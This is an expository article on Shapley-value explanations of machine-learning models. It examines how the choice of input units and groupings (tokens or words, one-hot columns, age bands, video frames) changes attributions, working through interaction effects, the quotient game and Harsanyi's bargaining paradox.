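# How the grouping of input variables changes Shapley-value explanations

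## Shapley values and the grouping of inputs

A Shapley-value explanation divides the output of a machine-learning model among the parts of its input. If a model gives a film review a high score for positive sentiment, the explanation assigns a number to each word. The numbers add up to the difference between that score and the score the model would give with no words. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in the early 1950s, as part of game theory, to divide the proceeds of a joint venture fairly among its participants. Machine-learning researchers later replaced the participants with words, pixels and columns of data.

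Attribution is the general name for such a division. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define it narrowly as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input feature. They also warn against reading it causally. Even if blood pressure is assigned a large share of a patient's predicted risk of death, lowering it would not necessarily lower the patient's risk. The attribution describes the model's output, and conclusions about the patient require further assumptions.

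Before dividing a model's output among its inputs, we have to decide what counts as one input. A language model may split the word "raining" into two tokens (the chunks of text it works with), "rain" and "-ing", and an explanation can treat these as two inputs or as one. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, point out that no theory settles whether to use tokens or words, pixels or regions of an image. The choice matters because the number for a word often differs from the sum of the numbers for its tokens. Here, a *variable* is the smallest unit in a given explanation, and a *group* is a set of variables that is to receive a single number.

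### What it means for a variable to be absent

Shapley's method requires knowing what every possible subset of players would earn. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Given the profit for every possible set of employees, the method calculates how much to pay each of them. A model doesn't provide the equivalent values for subsets of its inputs, because it only accepts a complete input. For example, it can't make a prediction for a patient whose weight is left out.

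Calculating Shapley values for a model requires a *value function*, v. For any set S of variables, v(S) is the model's output when the variables in S keep their real values and the rest are masked, meaning replaced with something else. With N as the set of all variables, v(N) is the output on the original input and v(∅) is the output with everything masked. Any single number can serve as the output. For classifiers, Zheng and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the correct class, so their attributions are in log-odds, not percentage points.

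Some inputs can be removed in an obvious way. To explain KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, Zheng and colleagues mask a stone by taking it off the board, which leaves a valid board. A patient record has no equivalent of an empty point. The simplest substitute is a fixed baseline value such as zero, but Chen and colleagues show that the results can be arbitrary, using a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs. With a baseline of all zeros, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1 in an equivalent model. An average baseline avoids this problem, but the average of a male/female variable falls between the two codes, and no record contains such a value. In images, a baseline gives too little credit to regions that resemble it.

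For these reasons researchers commonly average the model's output over many substitutes taken from data, and they do it in two main ways. *Marginal* filling-in takes the absent values from randomly chosen records, without regard to the values that are present. *Conditional* filling-in uses only values that go with the present ones. If a patient's height is present at two metres, the marginal method will happily try out a weight of 45 kilograms, and the conditional method mostly won't. Write f for the model, x for the input and X for a random record:

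- marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The two coincide when the variables are statistically independent, and as Sarpong and Commey note, they otherwise lead to different Shapley values.

Marginal and conditional filling-in can give different Shapley values for the same model and input. Suppose a model outputs 10 times its first variable and ignores its second. Each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal in the data. For the input (1, 1), the output is 10 and the expected output with both variables masked is 5, so the Shapley values must sum to 5. Under marginal filling-in, unmasking the second variable never changes the expected output, so the first variable gets all 5. Under conditional filling-in, knowing that either variable is 1 implies that the other is too, so unmasking either one first raises the expected output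 from 5 to 10, and each variable gets 2.5.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) treats giving irrelevant features nothing as an advantage of marginal filling-in, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that the marginal version guarantees this. By that standard, giving 2.5 points to a variable that the model ignores would be a mistake. Chen and colleagues cite an example beyond toy models, in which a mortality model does not use body mass index but conditional Shapley values still rank it as highly important because it correlates with arm circumference and systolic blood pressure.

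The case for the conditional choice starts from impossible inputs like the 45-kilogram giant. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) argues that, for programs that choose actions, marginal filling-in can produce states that cannot occur, where the program's behavior is hard to interpret. It also argues that zero attribution for unused features matters less than it seems, since most trained models make some use of every feature they get. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) raises another problem with the marginal choice. Models that fit the same data equally well can have quite different internal formulas, so marginal explanations can shift when a firm retrains its model, even if the predictions hardly change.

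In practice, the choice has often depended on how hard each version is to compute. Conditional filling-in requires estimating how the absent variables behave given the present ones. This is difficult when few records share the present values, and Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which hardly anyone in a dataset will share exactly. According to *InstaSHAP* (2025), baseline and marginal values have historically been the easiest to use because they work on the model more or less as it stands. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, whose 2017 SHAP method did much to popularise these explanations, first defined the value function conditionally, then suggested the marginal version because the conditional one was hard to compute.

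Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, conclude that the two choices suit different questions, which seems right. Marginal values describe the model's formula, which is what someone debugging it wants. Conditional values describe the information the inputs carry, which is more useful to someone who suspects that a model relies on race or sex through a correlated variable. What follows about groups applies to any v. But we can infer little about a group's value under one v from its value under another, so comparing definitions of group attribution only makes sense if v stays fixed.

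### The formula and its axioms

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". One way to picture it is to mask every variable and then unmask them one at a time in a random order. Each arrival changes the output by some amount. The Shapley value of variable i, written φ(i), is the average change at the moment when i arrives, over all possible orders. With n variables:

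φ(i) = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The last bracket is the change in output when i joins the set S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering. In the conditional version of the toy case, the second variable adds 5 in the half of the orders where it comes first and nothing in the half where it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5.

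An exact calculation needs v for every subset, which means 16 masked inputs for four variables and more than a million for twenty. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values by sampling, or uses the structure of a particular kind of model. The Go study avoided the problem by treating only ten stones as variables and leaving the rest of the board fixed.

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

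- *Efficiency.* The values add up to v(N) − v(∅). Game theorists normally assume that v(∅) is zero, but a fully masked input rarely gives an output of zero, so here the subtraction matters.
- *Symmetry.* Two variables that make the same difference to every set of other variables get the same value.
- *Null player.* A variable that never changes v gets zero.
- *Linearity.* If v is the sum of two value functions, each variable's value is the sum of its values under the two, and doubling v doubles every value.

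Uniqueness is a large part of the method's appeal, though it's less clear how strongly it justifies using the method. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) objects that the economic sense of the axioms does not carry over intuitively to attribution. Employees have a claim to fair treatment that pixels do not. Chen and colleagues add that the axioms hold for the game and not necessarily for the model. In the toy case, the second variable gets 2.5 even though the model ignores it. This does not violate the null-player axiom, because the variable changes v under conditional filling-in.

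The four Shapley axioms apply to a game with a fixed set of players. None of them relates the values computed with tokens as players to those computed with words as players, so an explanation can satisfy every axiom at both levels and still give the word "raining" a different value from the sum of the values for its tokens, "rain" and "-ing".

### Interaction effects

Breaking v into smaller pieces than the contributions of single variables helps show where such differences come from. The *interaction effect* I(T) is the part of the output that appears only when all the variables in T are present. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. Zheng and colleagues use the example "It was raining cats and dogs outside." A model may have learned that the four words "raining cats and dogs" together mean heavy rain. When all four are present, the output moves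 towards "heavy rain", and masking any one of them removes that effect.

For two variables the definition is

I({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The subtraction takes away what each variable achieves alone. Both v({1}) and v({2}) include the output of the fully masked input, so subtracting them removes that output once too often, and the last term puts it back. The same bookkeeping, called inclusion and exclusion, works for a set of any size:

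I(T) = Σ over all L ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |L|) × v(L)

Zheng and colleagues call these AND interactions, and also use OR interactions. Adding v(∅) to the effects of all non-empty subsets of S gives exactly v(S). The interaction effects therefore hold the same information as v, but show which variables act together.

An effect can be negative, and it can result from the masking rather than the model. In the conditional version of the toy case, each variable alone has an effect of 5, and the pair has an effect of 10 − 10 − 10 + 5 = −5, because the second variable adds nothing once the first is known. The model is just 10 times one variable, so it doesn't combine the two, and under marginal filling-in the −5 disappears. Anyone who finds an interaction between two correlated variables should check which kind of filling-in produced it before concluding that the model uses them together.

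Interaction effects also give a much shorter formula for the Shapley value:

φ(i) = Σ over all T that contain i of I(T) / |T|

The Shapley value divides each interaction effect I(T) equally among the variables in the set T. Game theorists have long known this result, and Zheng and colleagues prove a version that also covers OR interactions. If variables are added in a random order, I(T) enters the output when the last variable in T is added. Each variable in T is equally likely to be last, so it is credited with I(T) in a fraction 1/|T| of the orders. The size of each share therefore depends on the number of variables in T, which depends on what someone chose to count as one variable.

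### A game with four variables

A small game makes the consequences visible. It has four variables and only three interaction effects that are not zero:

I({1,2,3,4}) = 12, I({1,2}) = 6, I({2,3,4}) = 3

The pattern of the three sets comes from Zheng and colleagues. The sizes are arbitrary, and make the arithmetic come out in whole numbers. Set v(∅) to 0. Then v is 6 for {1,2}, {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}, it is 3 for {2,3,4}, it is 21 for all four variables, and it is 0 for every other set. No variable achieves anything alone. Splitting each effect equally among its members gives the Shapley values:

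| Variable | Share of 12 | Share of 6 | Share of 3 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 |

The longer formula gives the same result. Variable 1 adds 6 when it joins {2}, {2,3} or {2,4}, each with a weight of 1/12, and adds 21 − 3 = 18 when it joins {2,3,4}, with a weight of 1/4. The weighted contributions sum to 1.5 + 4.5 = 6.

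Suppose that variables 1 and 2 are two halves of a word, and a reader wants one number for the word. A *partition* divides all the variables into groups that do not overlap, and the reader has moved from the partition {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} to {1,2}, {3}, {4}. The value of the group {1,2} depends on how it is calculated. Adding up the values of its members gives 6 + 7 = 13, the *member sum*. Treating the group as one player in a game of three gives 11, the *merged-player value*. Counting only the interactions that include the whole group, as Zheng and colleagues propose, gives 12, the *whole-group share*.

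A *conflict* is a difference between a group's attribution and its member sum. The merged-player value of {1,2} differs from the member sum by 2, and the whole-group share differs from it by 1. Better measurement would not remove either conflict, because all three numbers are computed exactly from the same sixteen values of v.

The conflict raises two easily confused questions. The first is what a given group is worth, and the second is which groups to form. Once v and the group are fixed, answering the first means choosing a definition, and one can work out algebraically exactly what each definition counts and where any two differ. A definition is not enough to answer the second question, because it assigns a number to any group, even two pixels from opposite corners of a photograph. Four variables allow 15 different partitions and ten allow 115,975. Choosing among them requires some other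 basis, such as evidence that the model uses certain variables together, or the fact that people read words and not tokens.

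## How explanations change when the units change

In the four-variable game, merging variables 1 and 2 changed the players and nothing else. Comparisons on real models are seldom that clean. When someone redefines the units of an explanation, the numbers can move for three different reasons:

- *The players.* A different list of units receives credit. Any given masked input still produces the same output, but the calculation uses more or fewer of those inputs.
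- *The masked input.* The model receives different substitutes for the absent parts, or an altered version of the parts that are present, so v itself changes.
- *The estimation error.* The error in approximated Shapley values can depend on how many units there are.

It helps to know which of these caused a ranking to change, because more computation can reduce the estimation error but not the other two.

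### One category, several columns

Many models can't take a category such as marital status directly, so a programmer converts it into columns of zeros and ones. *One-hot encoding* makes a column for every level, so a married person has a 1 under "married" and a 0 in every other column. *Dummy encoding* leaves one level out, since a row of zeros already identifies it. Analysts commonly add up the Shapley values of these columns to get a single number for marital status, which is a member sum.

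*The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün, 2021) shows that the sum of the Shapley values of a category's encoded columns generally differs from the Shapley value of the category itself. The paper's test model multiplies three measurements by coefficients that depend on a category with levels a, b and c. The coefficients are (1, 3, 5) for a, (−5, −10, −8) for b and (6, 1, 0) for c. For an input with measurements −1.15, 3.51 and −1.28, the output is about 3.0 in category a, its actual category, but would be −19.1 in b and −3.4 in c. The category therefore has a large effect on the output, but the sign of its summed value changes between one-hot and dummy encoding and often differs from the sign of its Shapley value when it is treated as a single player.

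A smaller model of the same kind shows how this happens. Its output is a number times a coefficient, which is 6 in category a, −48 in b and 42 in c. The number is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the three categories are equally likely, and the number and category are independent. For the number 1 and category a, the output is 6. The expected output with all inputs masked is 0, so the Shapley values must sum to the difference, 6.

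| Players for the category | Value of the number | Total for the category |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 3 | 3 |
| Three columns (one-hot) | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Two columns, a left out | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Two columns, b left out | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| Two columns, c left out | 7 | −1 |

In the last row, the columns are "is it a?" and "is it b?". If the number and the second column are present and the first is masked, the category could still be a or c, so the expected coefficient is the average of 6 and 42, which is 24. Unmasking the first column lowers the output from 24 to 6, so that column gets −18 in that ordering. Averaged over all orderings, the first column gets −5 and the second gets 4, for a total of −1. The state "not b, but possibly a or c" exists only because the programmer used separate columns, since a category treated as one player is either known or unknown.

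The number's Shapley value also changes, from 3 to anything between −0.5 and 7, although its role in the model stays the same. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) likewise criticizes merging in general for changing the scores of variables outside the merged group, when one would expect those scores to stay the same.

To fix this, Amoukou and colleagues propose masking and unmasking all of a category's columns together. They prove that this recovers exactly the value the category would have had without encoding, as well as the correct values for the other variables. A later paper, *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021), adds that a continuous variable keeps its Shapley value when a smooth, reversible formula re-expresses it, for example by turning years into months, as long as the model is rewritten to match. Splitting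 one variable into several players, by contrast, distorts the values.

Their toy comparison changes only the set of players. The model makes the same predictions under every encoding, and the Shapley values are computed exactly, using conditional filling-in. This method never produces a record that belongs to two categories at once. Marginal filling-in can produce one when it fills the columns separately, and the model's output for such a record may be more or less arbitrary. The explanations could then differ because of the masked inputs as well as the set of players.

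In a test on real data, Amoukou and colleagues trained a random forest (a model that combines decision trees, in this case only two) on census records to predict income from marital status, type of employer, race and education. Switching from summed columns to one player per category changed the ranking of the four variables in 10% of 5,000 cases. In the example they plot, education goes from important to unimportant. But the 10% can't be attributed to the change of players alone, because they computed these values with TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models that makes substantial errors when variables are correlated. The later paper measured those errors on a simulated dataset with five correlated variables. TreeSHAP's relative errors summed to 3.31 over the five variables, or about two-thirds of the true value per variable. The total for the paper's proposed method was 0.90.

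### Age bands and merged races

Binning a variable can change its ranking even if the number of players stays the same. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained models on two sets of US census data from Virginia. They used the first, with 46,144 people and eight variables, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the second, with 25,524 people and sixteen variables, to predict public health insurance coverage. They then changed how age and race were represented while keeping the model and the SHAP software fixed.

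For one person in the income data, age ranked first among the variables when the model received the exact age. When Hwang and colleagues divided the age range into 12 equal-width bands and replaced each age with the median age in its band, age fell to fifth. Across their experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places, and it often dropped three to five places when it had started in first.

They explain the drop with a hypothetical loan applicant aged 30. If most people in the lender's data are older, 30 stands out, and age gets a large attribution. If the lender records only whether someone is under 50, the applicant is in the same group as nearly everyone else, and age gets a smaller attribution.

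In the 12-band example, age is a single player both before and after banding, so the set of players can't explain the fall. Banding changed the input instead. The model received a slightly different age for the person being explained, and different ages in the records that fill in for masked values. Banding also discards information, unlike a switch from years to months, so the result for reversible changes doesn't apply. The predicted class was the same in both cases, but the score behind it may have differed, so the two explanations may divide different totals. Hwang and colleagues used the same software for both explanations and didn't measure its error separately, but error alone seems unlikely to explain shifts this regular.

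The race results are harder to interpret. Merging White and Asian people into one category, or White and Black people, could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. One reason is that a merged category hides any difference in how the model treats its members. But Hwang and colleagues also calculate the importance of race by adding the values of its one-hot columns, a practice Amoukou and colleagues reject, and positive and negative values can cancel in the sum. The experiment shows that the choice of categories affects the measured importance of race, but not how much of the effect comes from merging and how much from adding.

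### Tokens, words and passages

The way a model splits text into tokens can change how the words rank. Suppose a model rates the severity of a weather warning and splits the phrase "heavy thunderstorms" into three tokens, "heavy", "thunder" and "storms". The word "heavy" adds 1 point by itself, and the phrase adds another 6 only when all three tokens are present. With tokens as players, "heavy" gets 1 + 2 = 3, and the two halves of "thunderstorms" get 2 each, for a sum of 4. With words as players, the 6 points split two ways, so "heavy" gets 4 and "thunderstorms" gets 3, which reverses their ranking. With the whole phrase as a single player, the phrase gets all 7 points, and the explanation no longer ranks the words within it.

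The numbers are invented, so they show that a reversal is possible but not how often it happens. But the mechanism is general. In a token-level explanation, a word that the model splits into more pieces gets a larger share of any joint effect that requires all of those pieces, whether the effect is positive or negative.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, treat parts of a prompt (tokens, sentences or concepts) as players, and score each shortened prompt by how similar the model's answer is to its answer to the full prompt. They prove that if the software queries the model again each time a shortened prompt recurs, the attributions may not add up to the total. The usual proof relies on the score of each intermediate shortened prompt appearing once with a plus sign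 and once with a minus sign, but the scores may not cancel if they come from two different answers.

Storing the first answer to each prompt and reusing it restores the sum. The result is still random, because each stored answer is a single draw and a second run could store a different one. The proof applies to fixed units, so it concerns only estimation error.

Stored answers also allow a fair comparison of tokens with words. For a prompt of ten words with two tokens each, an exact word-level explanation needs 1,024 masked prompts, while a token-level one needs more than a million. If masking a word means masking both of its tokens in the same way, the token-level calculation includes all 1,024 word-level prompts. Both calculations can then use the same stored answers, so they differ only in their players. The other million or so prompts contain word fragments, such as "heavy storms" or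 "heavy thunder", and the model will hardly ever have seen some of these strings. Its answers to these prompts affect only the token-level values.

Running a million prompts to explain one answer is impractical, so approximation is needed again. Naudot and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer prompts because it calculates Shapley values inside a short window of neighbouring units and always keeps the text outside it. A window of three tokens might cover a single word, while a window of three sentences might cover a paragraph. Changing the unit therefore also changes which interactions the approximation misses.

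### Frames and words in video

Questions about video combine very different kinds of units. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each whole frame as one player, and each word, number or punctuation mark as another, because they considered these the smallest pieces that mean something to a person. They masked a frame by setting it to zero and a word by replacing it with blank space. Earlier work they cite used finer pieces of text and square patches of images, or grouped the pixels that belong to one object.

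They summarise the result in two ways. *Modality contribution* adds up the absolute Shapley values of all frames, all words in the question and all words in the answers, and reports each total as a share of the whole. *Per-feature contribution* first divides each total by its number of frames or words. These are the shares for video on EgoSchema, a set of questions about three-minute first-person videos, where an equal three-way split would be 0.33:

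| Model | Frames | Video's share, totals | Video's share, per frame or word |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Pollard and Wray conclude that the models generally under-use video, and that single frames count for much less than single words. The totals support the claim about video on this dataset, but the comparison between frames and words depends heavily on what counts as a unit. For InternVideo, video ranks last by total but first by average. The models given the most frames have the lowest averages, as one would expect if neighbouring frames show much the same thing and share the credit.

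Suppose we grouped VideoLLaMA3's 180 frames into 18 clips of ten. If the frames in a clip all pushed the answer in the same direction, and merging them did not redistribute any interactions, a clip's value would be ten times that of an average frame. Video's per-unit share would then rise from 0.14 to about 0.62. Real frames are less uniform, and Pollard and Wray found that nearly identical ones can get very different values. Grouping frames whose values have opposite signs also changes the totals, because they use absolute values. Two frames worth 3 and −2 contribute 5 when counted separately, but a clip containing both contributes 1 if nothing else changes.

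Another test in the same paper avoids the problem by masking all of the video, all of the question or all of the answers at once. VideoLLaMA3's accuracy on EgoSchema was 70%. It fell by 26 percentage points without the video, 6 without the question and 48 without the answers. The totals give the same order (answers, then video, then question), but the per-unit averages put video last. The test used only 50 questions, so the 6-point drop is a difference of three correct responses, and the order is more reliable than the exact sizes. I would still trust the totals over the averages as a guide to how much this model relies on the video.

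None of this isolates a cause, because Pollard and Wray did not recalculate the values with clips or tokens as players. Changing the players might also change the masked inputs, if the new units needed another kind of mask, and could change the estimation error. Pollard and Wray sampled 5,000 subsets per question, a number they chose by testing FrozenBiLM, which uses ten frames, on one long question. The same number of samples may well give less accurate estimates for VideoLLaMA3, which has about 300 players on a typical EgoSchema question.

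### Choosing units to get a ranking

An analyst can pick the units before looking at the results, or try several and keep the most convenient. Hwang and colleagues show how a lender accused of age discrimination could choose age bands in the second way. They used an automated search to find bands that lower age in the importance ranking while leaving the predictions nearly unchanged. These bands generally hid the importance of age better than bands of equal width did. Earlier attacks on SHAP modified the model or hand-picked the records used for comparison, either of which an auditor might forbid, whereas age bands are common in data work and don't look suspicious.

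With an encoded category, the lender wouldn't need to search. In the three-category model above, the output is 6 whether the column for b or the column for c is left out. Leaving out the column for c gives the category a Shapley value of −1 and the numeric input a value of 7, so the category looks almost irrelevant. Leaving out the column for b gives the category 6.5 and the numeric input −0.5, so the category seems to account for everything.

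## First view: a group is one player

Amoukou and colleagues propose keeping or masking all the columns of an encoded category together, and the same method works for any group of variables. Once the analyst has chosen a partition, each group is one player and its attribution is its merged-player value.

Treating a group as one player fits the question people usually have in mind. An insurer who asks how much a customer's driving record raised a predicted risk wants to know what the whole record adds to everything else on file, not what one old claim would add without the others. Similarly, someone who asks about the word "thunderstorms" has little interest in how the model reacts to a fragment such as "heavy thunder", and merging the word's tokens keeps such fragments out of the calculation.

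The values of the merged players add up to v(N) − v(∅), because the groups are players in an ordinary game and Shapley's axioms apply to them. An explanation with three groups therefore accounts for the whole output.

Grouping can greatly reduce computation. An exact calculation needs v for 2^n sets of variables, but with m groups it needs v for only 2^m sets of groups. Fifty variables require about 10^15 values of v, while five groups of ten require 32. Each value can take many runs of the model. A direct marginal calculation takes 2^n runs for every record that supplies substitute values, according to *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023). With 1,000 records, the five groups take 32,000 runs, which is feasible for many models.

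### The quotient game

Game theorists call the game between groups the *quotient game*. Miroshnikov and colleagues define it for a partition into groups S₁, ..., Sₘ. For any set A of groups,

v_P(A) = v(the union of the groups in A)

The quotient game uses only the values of v for sets made up of whole groups. In the four-variable game with the partition {1,2}, {3}, {4}, it uses eight of the sixteen values. The output is 21 when all the groups are present, 6 when {1,2} is present but at least one other group is missing, and 0 when {1,2} is absent. The game leaves out v({2,3,4}) = 3 because that set contains variable 2 without variable 1.

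A group's merged-player value is its Shapley value in the quotient game. The group {1,2} adds 6 if it arrives first or second, and 21 if it arrives last. Each position has probability 1/3, so its merged-player value is the average, 11.

Interaction effects give the same number and show what goes into it. Say that a set T *touches* a group if at least one member of T belongs to that group, and write b(T) for the number of groups that T touches. Those groups share I(T) equally, just as the variables in T do when each is a separate player:

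merged-player value of S = Σ over all T that touch S of I(T) / b(T)

| Player | Share of I({1,2,3,4}) = 12 | Share of I({1,2}) = 6 | Share of I({2,3,4}) = 3 | Merged-player value | Member sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 13 |
| {3} | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| {4} | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 | 21 |

Merging variables 1 and 2 moves 2 points from them to variables 3 and 4, whose roles in the model have not changed.

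Researchers who measure the importance of a set of nodes in a network face a similar choice between merging and adding. Kucharczuk and Skibski (2026), in *Group Vitality Indices*, object that merging nodes alters the structure of the network. In their example, two irrelevant nodes at the edge of a graph become the centre of a long path when merged. This objection has less force for model explanations, because every value the quotient game uses was already a value of v, and only the weights change.

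Kucharczuk and Skibski use a different extension for their networks, the Union Shapley value. It gives a group I(T)/|T| for every set T that shares at least one member with it, however many they share. The group {1,2} would get 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, which includes only half of the 6-point effect its two members produce together. The values of the groups in a partition would also no longer always add up to the output, which is a serious drawback in an attribution.

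### The gap between merging and adding

The member sum gives S a share of I(T) in proportion to how many members of T it contains, which is |T∩S|/|T|. Subtracting it from the merged-player value gives the gap between the two:

gap = Σ over all T that touch S of I(T) × [ 1/b(T) − |T∩S|/|T| ]

If T lies wholly inside S, both fractions equal 1 and the bracket is zero. Only interactions that involve variables both inside and outside the group can cause a conflict. For example, the joint effect of the four words "raining cats and dogs" causes no conflict when we merge them, however strong it is.

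The sign is easy to find if every variable outside S remains a single player. Suppose T contains a members of S and k outsiders. It touches k + 1 players, and the bracket becomes

1/(k+1) − a/(a+k) = −k(a−1) / ((k+1)(a+k))

The bracket is zero if T has no outsiders or only one member of S, and negative otherwise. A positive interaction between two or more members of S and at least one outsider therefore lowers the merged-player value relative to the member sum, and a negative one raises it. In the four-variable game, the bracket is zero for {2,3,4} and −1/6 for {1,2,3,4}, which accounts for the whole gap of −2. If the outsiders are also grouped, b(T) shrinks and the bracket's sign can change.

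Besner (2021), in *Disjointly productive players and the Shapley value*, proves that merging two players who never interact leaves everyone else's Shapley value unchanged. Two players never interact if every set containing both has an effect of zero. The merged player's value is the sum of the two old values.

In the simplest case of a conflict, three variables matter only together. The output is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Each variable has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the values of variables 1 and 2 sum to 2/3. If these two are merged into one player, there are only two players, both are required, and each gets 1/2. The values differ because the last player to arrive gets all the credit. In a random order of three single variables, the last is variable 1 or 2 two times out of three, but the merged pair comes last only half of the time.

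The gap can be much larger for longer groups. Suppose a model flags a contract only if a clause of 19 words and one word elsewhere are all present. The clause has a member sum of 0.95 when words are the players, but it gets only 0.5 as a single player. An equal split is reasonable if the clause really is one unit, because masking either the clause or the other word removes the whole effect. But if the 19 words are separate, it's hard to see why grouping them should remove almost half of their credit.

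### Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox

Game theorists first encountered this result when studying people. In 1977, Harsanyi observed that people who bargain as one unit can end up worse off than if each had bargained alone. This was puzzling because one might expect players to join forces to strengthen their position.

Suppose three people can share a dollar only if all of them agree on how to divide it. If the solution treats them alike, each gets a third. If two of them appoint a joint negotiator, there are now two parties in equivalent positions, and each party gets half. The partners' combined share falls from about 67 cents to 50.

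According to Besner, Harsanyi noted that this happens under any solution that distributes the full proceeds and treats symmetric players equally. The conflict in the three-variable case therefore doesn't depend on the details of Shapley's formula, because any attribution method with those two properties must give 2/3 before the merger and 1/2 after it.

Giving up the first property only partly helps. The Banzhaf value, another measure of a player's contribution, gives equal weight to every subset of the other players. According to Besner, Lehrer (1988) characterised it partly by the rule that a merged pair gets the sum of its members' values. In the three-variable case, each variable has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and the merged pair has 1/2, as the rule requires. But the values add up to 3/4 before the merger and 1 after it, while the output is 1 throughout. The rule also covers only pairs.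 If we merge all three variables at once, the group gets 1, although its members' values sum to 3/4.

The paradox doesn't affect every merger. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, discusses a three-player example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which the paradox depends on what two of the players know. Players 1 and 2 can each earn 1 alone, and player 3 can earn 43/16 alone. Either of the first two can earn 31/8 with player 3, and all three together can earn 83/16. With complete information, players 1 and 2 can earn 5/2 as a pair, and bargaining as one unit raises their combined payoff by 1/16. When the players have different information, incentive problems limit the pair to 2, and bargaining as one unit lowers their combined payoff by 1/48.

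The gap formula reproduces both results. The bracket for two members and one outsider is −1/6. With complete information, the three-way interaction is −3/8, so the pair gains 1/16 by merging. Otherwise, the interaction is 1/8, so the pair loses 1/48. The less the pair can earn without player 3, the more of the total depends on all three players, and the more the pair loses by merging.

Vidal-Puga cites Chae and Heidhues, who argue that merging replaces several people's "rights to talk" with a single one. Vidal-Puga builds a bargaining model in which groups get to make proposals in proportion to their size. Under these rules, players 1 and 2 gain 1/16 by forming a group in both versions of the example.

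An analyst could copy this by weighting each group by its number of variables, but the results would be odd. In the example, a pair with double weight gets 2/3 of the three-way interaction, as it did before merging. But its share of the interaction between players 1 and 3, and of the interaction between players 2 and 3, rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which produces the gain of 1/16.

With size weights, adding words the model ignores could also raise a group's value. Vidal-Puga accepts a similar effect in bargaining, where a person who contributes nothing might still strengthen a coalition's position. The unweighted merged-player value doesn't have this weakness, since a variable that never changes v has no interaction effects to share.

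### groupShapley

In *groupShapley* (2021), Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas proposed merged-player values as a practical way to explain models with many inputs. They built the method into the shapr software package, and a later description of the package, *shapr* (2025), still lists group explanations among its features.

One motive for treating a group as one player was to reduce computation. Another was that closely related variables share credit among themselves, which can leave a long list of small values that are hard to interpret. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing the members' individual Shapley values, since the sum takes longer to compute and isn't a proper Shapley value. The sum does take longer to compute, but the second objection assumes that the groups are the players, which is the matter in dispute. The sum is generally not a Shapley value of the quotient game,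 where the groups are the players, but it is a sum of proper Shapley values from the original game.

Jullum and colleagues and Miroshnikov and colleagues both prove that the two methods give the same values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent of each other. Variables in different groups then have no interactions, so every bracket in the gap formula is zero. Jullum and colleagues say that real cases rarely meet these conditions.

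An example by Miroshnikov and colleagues shows what happens when the first condition fails. A model multiplies variable 2 by variable 3 and ignores variable 1, but variables 1 and 2 are related in the data. Variable 3 is independent of both, and all three have mean zero. Suppose variable 2 is 4 and variable 3 is 3, so the output is 12, and the expected value of variable 2 given variable 1 is 2. Under conditional filling-in, the Shapley values of variables 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 4 and 7. The member sum of {1,2} is therefore 5, but its merged-player value is 6. The gap arises because variable 1 carries some of the same information as variable 2, which makes the three-way interaction −6. The gap equals −1/6 of that interaction, which is 1.

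Jullum and colleagues also measured the gap in simulations with ten variables, split either into groups of four, four and two or into five pairs. For linear models, the gap grew as the correlation between variables increased, and it was generally larger for the partition with bigger groups. This makes sense because conditional filling-in creates interactions between correlated variables even if the model just adds them up. When the variables were independent, adding products of two variables from different groups to the linear model caused no gap, because the formula gives each group half of such an interaction with or without merging.

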